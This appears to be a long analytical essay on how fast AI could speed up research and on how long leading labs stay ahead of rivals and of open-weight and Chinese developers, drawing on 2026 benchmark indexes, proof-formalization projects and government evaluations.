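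Some evidence supports the gain in quality. Greenblatt compares GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which he thinks had 10 to 30 times the effective compute. On exams where the spread of human scores is known, GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better, with gains ranging from 0.5 on the SAT, a US college entrance test, to 1.4 on the verbal part of a graduate school entrance exam. From this and similar comparisons, he estimates a gain of around 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold rise in effective compute. He prefers standard deviations to rank for measuring AIs well above the human range, and the million-fold rise takes an AI about six standard deviations past the best humans.

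But these exams cover only the human range of ability, and Greenblatt admits that the benefit of further ability could fall off soon above it. In some fields, being six standard deviations better than the best person may not improve the results much. This doubt applies less to his starting point, a million researcher-equivalents each about as good as the tenth-best human. They would be an enormous workforce even if AI never got any smarter.

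### Teams of agents in 2026

Nobody has yet run a team of this size on open-ended research, but developers have run much smaller teams on mathematics. Two projects in 2026 used dozens of agents (models that work through long tasks by themselves) to formalize famous proofs. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step.

In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had begun a shared effort to formalize the proof in 2024 and expected it to take years. Anthropic's agents finished in 11 days, proving about 30,300 intermediate theorems, or one every half minute, and writing 13 million lines of Lean code.

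Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform built at Columbia University. It keeps all the statements in one structure, linked by their proofs, so that people and agents can work on different parts at once (DAPLab, 2026). Each statement also has a plain-language description, which lets agents find and reuse each other's work. Copies of a model don't automatically share what they learn, and in this case running many of them was of little use until they had a well-organized shared record.

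The second, longer project was to formalize the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), one Lean user thought the proof was hopelessly long for humans to formalize, but that AI might manage it soon. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company formalized the proof in 24 days, with 43.1 million lines of Lean.

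For comparison, 15 people took six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, which is one part of the classification. That figure comes from *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), a Chinese science newspaper's report on a related project at Tsinghua University.

People did more in Axiom's project than in Anthropic's. For Fermat, one researcher provided the mathematical guidance through occasional short instructions, such as a request to finish a certain theorem soon. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed the agents and gave them an initial blueprint that divided the proof into 108 milestones. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors. The work exposed 34 notable problems in the published proof, and fixing the most serious one required a new theorem. According to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩*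 (2026), the group theorists Lyons and Solomon worked with Axiom on that repair, which drew on a theory Solomon had published in 1976.

Formalization suits large teams unusually well. One agent can assume an earlier theorem and use it to prove a later one, while another agent proves the earlier one. Lean checks each piece, so no agent has to trust or reread another's work, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. The goal is also fixed in advance. METR found models poor at designing good evaluations, a task that has none of these advantages.

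Both teams mostly followed arguments that humans had already found. Their success is good evidence that copies working day and night can finish in weeks what would take people years, but it is weaker evidence about research where nobody knows how to reach the answer.

Even in formalization, parallel work gave the Tsinghua team a limited speedup. The proof of one of its theorems involved 30,298 statements, and the longest chain in which each statement depended on the one before had 458. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for those it relied on, unlimited agents could finish 66 times as fast as a single agent. In practice, running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast. That speedup also depended on how many agents the team ran at once, so more agents might have increased it.

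### Where more copies help less

Many projects include work that faster thinking can't shorten. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project and AI does that part s times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. With AI that thinks 30 times as fast, a project that is 90% thinking speeds up by a factor of 7.7. A project that is half thinking and half growing crops, building a factory or waiting for patients to recover doesn't quite double its speed. Greenblatt accordingly expects AIs to outcompete people by the largest margin where thinking is the main constraint, though he believes this covers most of the fields that matter.

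Research on AI itself needs little physical work, but it does need experiments, which have to share a limited supply of chips. Opinions differ on how severe this constraint is. Forethought cites interviews for the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI researchers guessed that they would progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, though few of them had experienced such a situation. If they are right, 30 times as many researchers sharing the same chips would each work at a little under half their usual pace. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives 18% of their usual pace, even before counting duplicated effort.

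Human decisions also cause delays. Davidson and Houlden exclude these delays from their scenario by assuming that nobody pauses to understand the AIs' results, check their safety or assess legal risks. Suppose AIs do a month's work in a day and their managers then take a week to review it. The cycle would last eight days, and doubling the AIs' speed would save only half a day.

Spending more on AI labour can also stop being worthwhile. METR (2026) proposes measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget beyond which humans give better value for money. Its first example is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimates that each further 1% improvement there costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. An agent may find the first improvements for much less but be worse value than a human for later ones.

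On some problems, one good idea helps more than any number of extra workers. After a large prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem was announced in 1908, people produced 621 incorrect proofs within a year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, but a reviewer found a gap in it. Wiles worked on the gap for a year, partly with a former student, and closed it with an approach he had earlier discarded.

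Copies of one model may be even less help on such problems than the same number of people, because they tend to share blind spots. GPT-5, for example, failed every time on about a third of METR's tasks near the limit of its ability. Running a hundred copies could raise its success rate on such tasks from half to about two thirds, if someone could tell which answers were right, but the remaining third would need a better model.

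In AI research, a small margin in ability could matter more than thousands of extra copies of the AI. Greenblatt notes that the best research scientist at an AI company gets much more out of the same computing power than the median one. If chips for experiments are scarce, an AI slightly better than that scientist at choosing experiments would make better use of all the company's chips.

### How many copies the chips allow

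Every running copy uses computing power and memory. In a 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Under Davidson and Houlden's formula, 4.6 times as many copies would speed up software research by only about 60% if experiments got no extra computing power.

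The total amount of work AI agents could do is already large, however. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI chips can be made from the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, since this component limits chip production. It then multiplies that number by the number of agents each chip can run. Using today's most capable models around the clock, these agents could work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Because a nonstop agent works 4.2 times as many hours as an employee, this is roughly 33 million to 170 million agents. Slow data centre construction could delay them.

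Thirty thousand copies would use at most 0.1% of this capacity. Even if the first AI to surpass the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks needed a hundred times as much hardware per copy as today's best models, 30,000 copies would use less than 10% of it.

No single developer has all those chips. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A developer that wants a huge workforce of AI researchers has to take chips from its paying customers or from the experiments those researchers need.

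Once a rival with a comparable supply of chips has a model as good as the leader's, it can run about as many copies at about the same speed. The leader's advantage in numbers over that rival lasts only until then.

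## How long does the leading lab stay ahead of its closest rivals?

Since early 2024, a rival company has typically needed about three months to match the best public AI model. The shortest leads lasted about three weeks and the longest lasted seven months. Before that, OpenAI led with GPT-4 for almost a year.

These leads are between public models and depend on release dates and benchmark scores. AI companies also have unreleased models, so the real leads could be months longer or shorter.

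### How long the leaders lasted

Epoch AI worked out which model had the highest score on its capabilities index, the ECI, on each date since OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. GPT-4 stayed in first place for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on February 29, 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took first place and kept it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 stayed in first place the longest, at 98 days.

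The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* gives two interpretations of this record: GPT-4 was far ahead of its time, so rivals needed a long while to match it, and competition has become much fiercer since then.

The seven-week figure makes the leading company's position look weaker than it was, because OpenAI often overtook its own models. Epoch AI's published scores as of September 1, 2026 also show 17 leading models after GPT-4. OpenAI made 12 of them, Anthropic three and Google two. In eight of the 17 changes of first place, one OpenAI model replaced another. Stays in first place are much longer if a company's consecutive leading models count as a single stay.

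| Company in first place | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to February 2024 | 50 weeks |
| Anthropic | February to April 2024 | 6 weeks |
| OpenAI | April to June 2024 | 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | June to September 2024 | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | September 2024 to March 2025 | 28 weeks |
| Google | March to April 2025 | 2 to 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | April to November 2025 | 31 weeks |
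| Google | November to December 2025 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | December 2025 to June 2026 | 26 weeks |
| Anthropic | From June 2026 | At least 9 weeks |

OpenAI was in first place for about four fifths of this time. Its rivals may still have been close behind, since a company can stay in front by releasing a better model shortly before anyone matches its old one. For the 16 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median lead, measured as the time until a rival reached the same score, was 90 days, according to Epoch AI's September scores. OpenAI matched each of Google's two leading models within about three weeks, but no rival matched OpenAI's o3 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro seven months later.

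Small differences in score can greatly change the measured length of a lead. xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.15 points of o3 after 12 weeks, and a slightly better result would have cut o3's lead from 216 days to 84. Claude Opus 4.6 fell 0.09 points short of GPT-5.2 Pro after eight weeks, so GPT-5.2 Pro's measured lead lasted another ten weeks, until Opus 4.7.

The leading lab's lead has fallen by about three quarters in time but by only about 40% in capability, because the frontier now advances faster. It rose by about six points a year before reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and by 14 points a year afterwards. GPT-4's 352-day lead amounted to nearly six points at the earlier pace, while a 90-day lead amounts to about three and a half points at the later pace.

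### Less than one point apart

In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 appeared to take first place from GPT-5.5 Pro, by 161 points to 160. ProPakistani reported that this was Anthropic's first time at the top of the index since 2024. However, in the data behind Epoch AI's analysis of leads, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 161.29 to 161.00. In the September version Fable 5 was ahead again, by 162.48 to 161.71.

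Epoch AI refits its index as it adds benchmarks and models, and old scores shift slightly each time. When two models are this close, those shifts are enough to change their order, and with it the record of which lab led when. If GPT-5.5 Pro was really the better model, OpenAI's most recent lead didn't end in June.

The September scores have 90% uncertainty ranges of 159.3 to 165.8 for Fable 5 and 159.0 to 164.9 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If the errors in the two scores were independent, there would be about a 60% chance that Fable 5 is the more capable model by this measure. The errors probably aren't independent, because the models share many benchmarks, and a benchmark that is harder than Epoch AI thinks lowers both scores. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change of method meant partly to address this problem by allowing direct comparisons between models.

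Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. It says several leads would have lasted moderately longer if it had counted only statistically significant increases. Even GPT-4's lead ended when another model scored about 0.3 points higher, though the uncertainty ranges for both scores were several points wide.

The same thing happens on other scales. On September 4, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, added harder tasks to its Intelligence Index and gave more weight to private tests, which developers can't train their models to pass. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came first, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By September 9, the company had replaced one test with a newer version and added another, and these changes brought the two models level at 53.

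A larger gap can also close quickly. On June 10, Artificial Analysis put Fable 5 nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model. On July 9, it put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol one point behind Fable 5, and on July 17, it put the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K3 within three points of Fable 5.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in late 2026

By November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI shared the lead, and which company ranked first depended on the test. On November 17, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but called the model bad at software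 engineering.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that the same two models top the ECI. Hong gave them and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic overall but behind it in software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI score of 166 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics, but it scored 164 on software engineering, against 167 for Fable 5.1. A claim about which lab leads therefore needs to specify the skill, as does a claim that an AI is superhuman.

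Google's position changed more than theirs. In early September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that Google's flagship model had still not appeared. On September 4, Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh among AI developers, behind a recovering Meta in third place. Before Gemini 4 came out, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* that Google's odds of reaching the frontier again "have dropped to zero."

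By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' index. GPT-6 Astra, which had tied for first place ten weeks earlier, scored about 57 on the same version. OpenAI retook the lead from Google only by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, which gained five points. Google's seventh place in September had been a very poor measure of its ability.

A company can also lead on price when its model only ties a rival's on scores. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at a cost of $3.26 per task, compared with $7.63. If prices reflect running costs, OpenAI could complete more than twice as many of these tasks as Fable 5.1's developer on the same budget. A company with a slightly weaker but much cheaper model might therefore get more work done than its rival by running more copies.

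### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* reports that Anthropic expected another company to need six to 18 months to release anything similar. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days after Mythos Preview.

Within weeks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos. AISI also gave each model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which no model had completed before Mythos. Mythos succeeded in three of its ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two.

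Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the new version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI remarked that a large gain in capability doesn't always require a new model release.

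Ten attempts per model are too few to show reliably which is better. If two equally good models had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, a given model would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time. AISI's shorter tasks didn't separate the two models either. On the six that would take a human expert more than eight hours, with a tight limit on how much text a model could process, Mythos solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time.

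Better evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index that mostly measures how well a model can exploit a known flaw. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. According to Epoch AI, earlier reports conflicted because some testers had used an early version of Mythos that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and because many of the first comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Newer, harder tests showed a clear difference between the two models.

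Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, but GPT-5.5 was above the trend too, so Mythos led OpenAI's model by about four months of progress at the trend rate. If OpenAI had improved at that rate from April 23, it would have reached the level of Mythos in late August.

On at least one test, OpenAI seems to have caught up at about that time. ExploitBench, which asks models to exploit flaws in a browser's code, was among the benchmarks where Mythos had gained most. By September 4 OpenAI had announced a new model that scores 100% on it, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. This was about five months after Anthropic first shared Mythos, slightly sooner than the low end of Anthropic's estimate. A perfect score can't show whether OpenAI had also caught up with Anthropic's later models, and OpenAI may have passed the level of Mythos some time before September.

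Anthropic's lead in this one skill probably lasted between four and five months, which is longer than the 90-day lead typical of overall scores and well within the range of past leads. The early reports of parity were too hasty, as was the idea that Anthropic led by a year or more.

### Two discoveries, each announced twice

In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic twice announced the same major result in theoretical computer science at nearly the same time. OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 26, and Anthropic also posted one. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

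On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, which, like the determinant, is computed from a square table of numbers. Over ordinary numbers, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow called this the year's most important result in computational complexity, at least for now.

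The two companies' best models seem equally capable, since both succeeded within days of each other after specialists had tried and failed for decades. That timing would be a remarkable coincidence if the models were far apart in ability.

But companies choose when to publish. If OpenAI and Anthropic had found their proofs of VP ≠ VNP independently, and OpenAI was equally likely to publish on any day from three months before Anthropic to three months after, the chance of both publishing on the same day would be about 1 in 180. They probably either agreed on a date or reacted to each other. A company with a finished proof has a strong reason to release it as soon as a rival does, because otherwise it will lose the credit. Discoveries made months apart would then come out at the same time.

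But whatever explains the timing, OpenAI either had a proof ready on November 23 or could produce one within hours. So its AI could solve the problem by that date, but it is unknown how much earlier each company could have solved it.

A rival's announcement can also make the problem easier. Once a company knows that someone has refuted a hypothesis, it can stop using its models to look for a proof, and a published method reveals far more. Unless the news leaked, OpenAI's announcement couldn't have helped Anthropic refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because Claude found the algorithm ten days before OpenAI released its work. No similar date shows that the second proof of VP ≠ VNP was independent.

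The October pair is therefore the better evidence of parity, but the size of the lead still depends on when OpenAI's model found its own refutation. The companies were within two weeks of each other if it did so in early October, but if it did so in August, OpenAI was about two months ahead, a lead not visible from the announcement dates.

Two matching pairs are also a selective sample. OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture and Anthropic's helped to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, but without a list of failed attempts, outsiders can't tell whether either company had also tried the other's problem. Even where both succeed, one may have used far more computing power than the other. A fair comparison would need the date of every serious attempt and the computing power it used.

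### What release dates hide

Companies use a new model internally before they release it, and some wait much longer than others. Suppose the leader waits for a time w₁ between reaching a level of capability and releasing a model at that level, and the follower waits for a time w₂. Then

public lead = internal lead + w₂ − w₁

A leader that is three months ahead internally, but waits four months to release while its rival waits one, will appear to have no lead. If the leader waits one month and the rival waits four, the lead will appear to be six months.

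OpenAI's o3 had such a delay. Epoch AI's records date its first publication to December 20, 2024 and its release to April 16, 2025, 117 days later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place in between. In Epoch AI's September scores, o3 is about 2.4 points above Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the December version of o3 was already as good as the released one, Google was never actually ahead that spring, and OpenAI's two long periods in first place, before and after Google's, would become a single lead of about 14 months, from September 2024 to November 2025.

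Anthropic was in a similar position a year later. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, 2026, Anthropic's best public model, Claude Opus 4.7, was nearly six points behind. At the average pace of 14 points a year, a gap that size takes about five months to close, but Anthropic closed it in 47 days with Fable 5. Artificial Analysis describes Fable 5 as the first public model of the Mythos class, and Anthropic had been sharing Mythos Preview with selected organizations since before GPT-5.5 Pro came out. Anthropic may therefore already have been level with OpenAI, or ahead, when GPT-5.5 Pro extended OpenAI's official lead.

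The index can't show whether it was. Epoch AI's data includes entries for an early version of Mythos Preview and for AI co-mathematician, an unreleased Google DeepMind system, but neither has an ECI score. Outsiders learn of such models when a company discloses them. OpenAI also uses its models before releasing them, and it says GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics before its launch.

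The top-ranked model may not be available to customers. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 first on its index, then noted a week later that nobody could use it. Mythos Preview was released to only about 40 organizations. Customers without access get no use from such a model, but its developer can still use it for research.

The delay in releasing o3 gives a rough idea of how much a public lead can differ from an internal one. If one company can wait 117 days longer than another to release a model, a company with a 90-day public lead could be anywhere from nearly seven months ahead internally to about four weeks behind.

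## How far behind are open-weight and Chinese developers?

On public benchmarks in 2026, the best open-weight and Chinese models usually matched the scores the leading American models had reached two to six months earlier. On tests with private questions, the lag was more often six to ten months.

Anyone can download the weights (trained parameters) of an open-weight model, while a closed model is available only through a service its developer controls. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American models are closed, so estimates for Chinese and for open-weight developers now describe mostly the same models. They did not in 2024, because an American model, Meta's Llama 3.1, was the best open-weight model for part of the year.

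### Matching dates

The usual way to measure a lag is to count back from the follower's release date to the first day a frontier model reached the same score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index that Artificial Analysis designed to compare models across several years. He counted from the day each model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Weights public | Frontier first at that level | Lag at release |
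|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 23, 2024 | May 13, 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, China) | January 20, 2025 | September 12, 2024 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | July 27, 2026 | April 23, 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | November 4, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 1, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 175 days |

Ergo was the best American open-weight model in December, and it was about three months further behind than the best Chinese one.

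The lag depends on which date counts as the release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and promised the weights for November 4, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Using the launch date instead of the weights date cuts the lag from 64 days to 52. The launch date is better for judging how far Moonshot was behind Anthropic, and the weights date for judging when everyone else could run a model that good.

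A lag also grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model, because it is counted from the date the frontier first reached the follower's best score to the present. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. Kimi K3's lag started at 95 days and had reached 195 by the time its successor's weights came out.

If a developer is always L days behind at release and releases a better model every R days, its average lag is L + R/2. With a lag of 64 days at release and 100 days between releases, the average is 114 days. A follower's lag is smallest on the day it releases a model, so release-day figures aren't directly comparable with averages over time.

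One release can narrow the gap quickly. Artificial Analysis expected the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to cut the gap between open and closed models on its main index from 12 points to 3, according to the Chinese technology column *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). The model followed two quiet months in which many people in China wondered whether the country's developers could still compete.

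Frontier scores rise in steps, which tends to shorten the measured lag. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had 151.6 points, between OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.0 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Gemini 3 Pro came out 153 days before Kimi K2.6, so date matching gives a lag of five months. But Kimi K2.6 scored below Gemini 3 Pro and had overtaken only GPT-5, which was 256 days old. Drawing a straight line between the two American releases would put the lag at about 208 days, or nearly seven months.

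Even that precision is doubtful, because the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 was 148.4 to 159.3. That range extends from below GPT-5 almost to GPT-5.5 Pro, the best public model at the time.

### Three months, four months and seven months

Epoch AI has published three averages, each with a different rule for deciding when a follower has caught up.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been about 3.5 months behind closed models since January 2023 (90% interval: 1.1 to 5.3 months). For each score that both kinds of model had reached, it measured how much later open-weight models reached it. It counted an open-weight model as matching a closed one if the difference in their scores was not statistically significant. For example, DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, counted as matching GPT-4, with 126, after 14 months.

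In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag at four months. This time, for each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and measured how long the frontier had been significantly better than that model.

The increase from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight developers lost ground. Four months is well inside the earlier estimate's interval, and the calculation had changed. The newer method averages over days, so it includes the waiting time since the last release and the frontier's newest levels, which no open-weight model had reached. The 2025 method left those levels out because their catch-up times were still unknown.

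Epoch AI found that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind the frontier between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. American developers made every frontier model in that period. The maximum lag of 14 months came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

Epoch AI's average lags, seven months for Chinese models and three for open-weight models, don't show that Chinese developers were four months behind other open-weight developers. Epoch AI was stricter with the Chinese models, treating two scores as equal only if they were within one point. American open-weight models also lowered the open-weight average. Until September 2024, Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the open-weight lag briefly disappeared while the Chinese lag continued.

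Llama 3.1 also shows how much the choice of index affects the estimated lag. Raschka's 71-day lag is measured from the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, whereas Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 equal to a better model released that June.

### An eight-point gap

Epoch AI's four-month lag came with an average capability gap of eight points. At the 15 points a year that the frontier has been gaining, eight points take

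8 / 15 × 12 = 6.4 months,

which is over two months longer than the lag from date matching.

Most of the difference comes from the allowance for uncertainty. Epoch AI refits its index on resampled benchmark scores and counts an open-weight model as caught up with an older frontier model if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refits. So a model can count as caught up even when its score is probably lower. The frontier usually gains only about five points in four months, so the allowance in effect disregards the other three points of the gap. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have a strictly higher score, the average lag grew from four months to six, close to the 6.4 months from the division.

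The six-month figure is the better estimate of when an open-weight model probably matched the older one, because the four-month figure measures how recently the data still could not rule out a tie.

The conversion from points to months also depends on how fast the frontier advances. In Epoch AI's May scores, the frontier rose from 147.3 with o3 in April 2025 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro a year later. At that pace of 12 points a year, a gap of eight points equals eight months.

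### Looking back and looking ahead

All these lags look backward, and they predict the lead only if the follower climbs the remaining distance as fast as the leader did.

On December 3, 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. The top score had risen by those 31 points in 93 days, which was unusually fast. Since June it had risen roughly 45 points in 177 days, and at that average pace 31 points take about four months. An open-weight developer would need to improve as fast as the leader did in those 93 days to reach 368 points by early March.

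When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, DeepSeek-R1 was 216 days behind the frontier by Raschka's dates. A forecast based on that lag would have had a Chinese model reaching o3's level in mid-November. Epoch AI's end-of-year review found that none had yet surpassed it. Kimi K2.5 scored higher than o3 in late January 2026, 286 days after o3's release. The 70-day difference is approximate because the two counts use different indexes, but a longer lag is what one would expect if the frontier had just taken a large step.

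A lag can also overstate the time a follower needs to catch up, because the follower may have a better model nearly ready. Moonshot's position improved greatly between October 22 and October 23, though its researchers presumably had the same knowledge on both days.

### Public and private tests

Developers can study a public benchmark, train on similar problems or accidentally include its questions in their training data. They can do much less of this with a private benchmark. If followers depend on it more than leaders do, public benchmark scores will make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

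In spring 2026, open-weight models were roughly eight to ten months behind closed models on eight private benchmarks, but only four to six months behind on nine public ones. Each benchmark has score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and the lag is the time between a closed model first passing a threshold and an open-weight model passing it. For example, R1 passed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

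Some of this difference could have causes other than training for the test. People who run private benchmarks often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer's own service, so they use other companies that host the same open-weight model. A badly configured host can make the model perform worse. Some closed developers have also had more exposure to supposedly private questions, which would raise their scores and exaggerate the lag.

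CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, avoided the hosting problem when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It ran the weights on rented servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and checked that it could reproduce one of the developer's published scores. The model was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, but in CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

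| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing real software problems (public) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Translating programs into another language (private) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek's model was close behind on the public tests and far behind on the private ones. The public tests in this table are also easier, which narrows the gaps between scores, so difficulty as well as secrecy probably explains part of the pattern.

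CAISI combined all its tests into one Elo-style rating, which put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's.

CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found a shorter lag. The Chinese model, released in June, matched GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. In hacking, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the model scored 42% on CAISI's private translation test, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

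The same two models look much closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis' main index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind on that index, compared with CAISI's estimates of eight and six months. The choice of tests therefore changed the estimated lag by a factor of nearly four for DeepSeek V4 Pro and nearly two for GLM-5.2.

CAISI has a stake in the result. When its parent agency, NIST, announced an earlier DeepSeek evaluation, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick cited it as proof that "American AI dominates." But CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing DeepSeek V4 Pro's results, and private benchmarks run by other groups point to a similar lag.

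Kimi K3 also received conflicting evaluations in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the evaluator Arena had ranked the model above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building websites and other user interfaces. AISI and CAISI then jointly examined its hacking ability, and their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below that of the newest frontier models. Both results can be true, since a model can catch up in one skill long before another.

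Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, presumes that leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American ones do, because they want to appear close behind. But he thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to this alone, and calls the models genuinely strong. That seems right, because a model that was only good at practising for tests would not have matched six-month-old American models on CAISI's tests.

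Open-weight and Chinese models may be further behind on ordinary work than even private benchmarks suggest. Private benchmarks, like public ones, favour tasks with checkable answers, and developers train on such tasks too. Closed developers also have more business customers, and learn from their use where the models fail.

### Has the lag shrunk since 2023?

The lag is now much shorter than the 14 months Chinese developers took to match GPT-4. Whether it has grown or shrunk since early 2025 depends on the measure.

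Open-weight models have gained ground most clearly in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. However, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, so the gap may have stopped shrinking.

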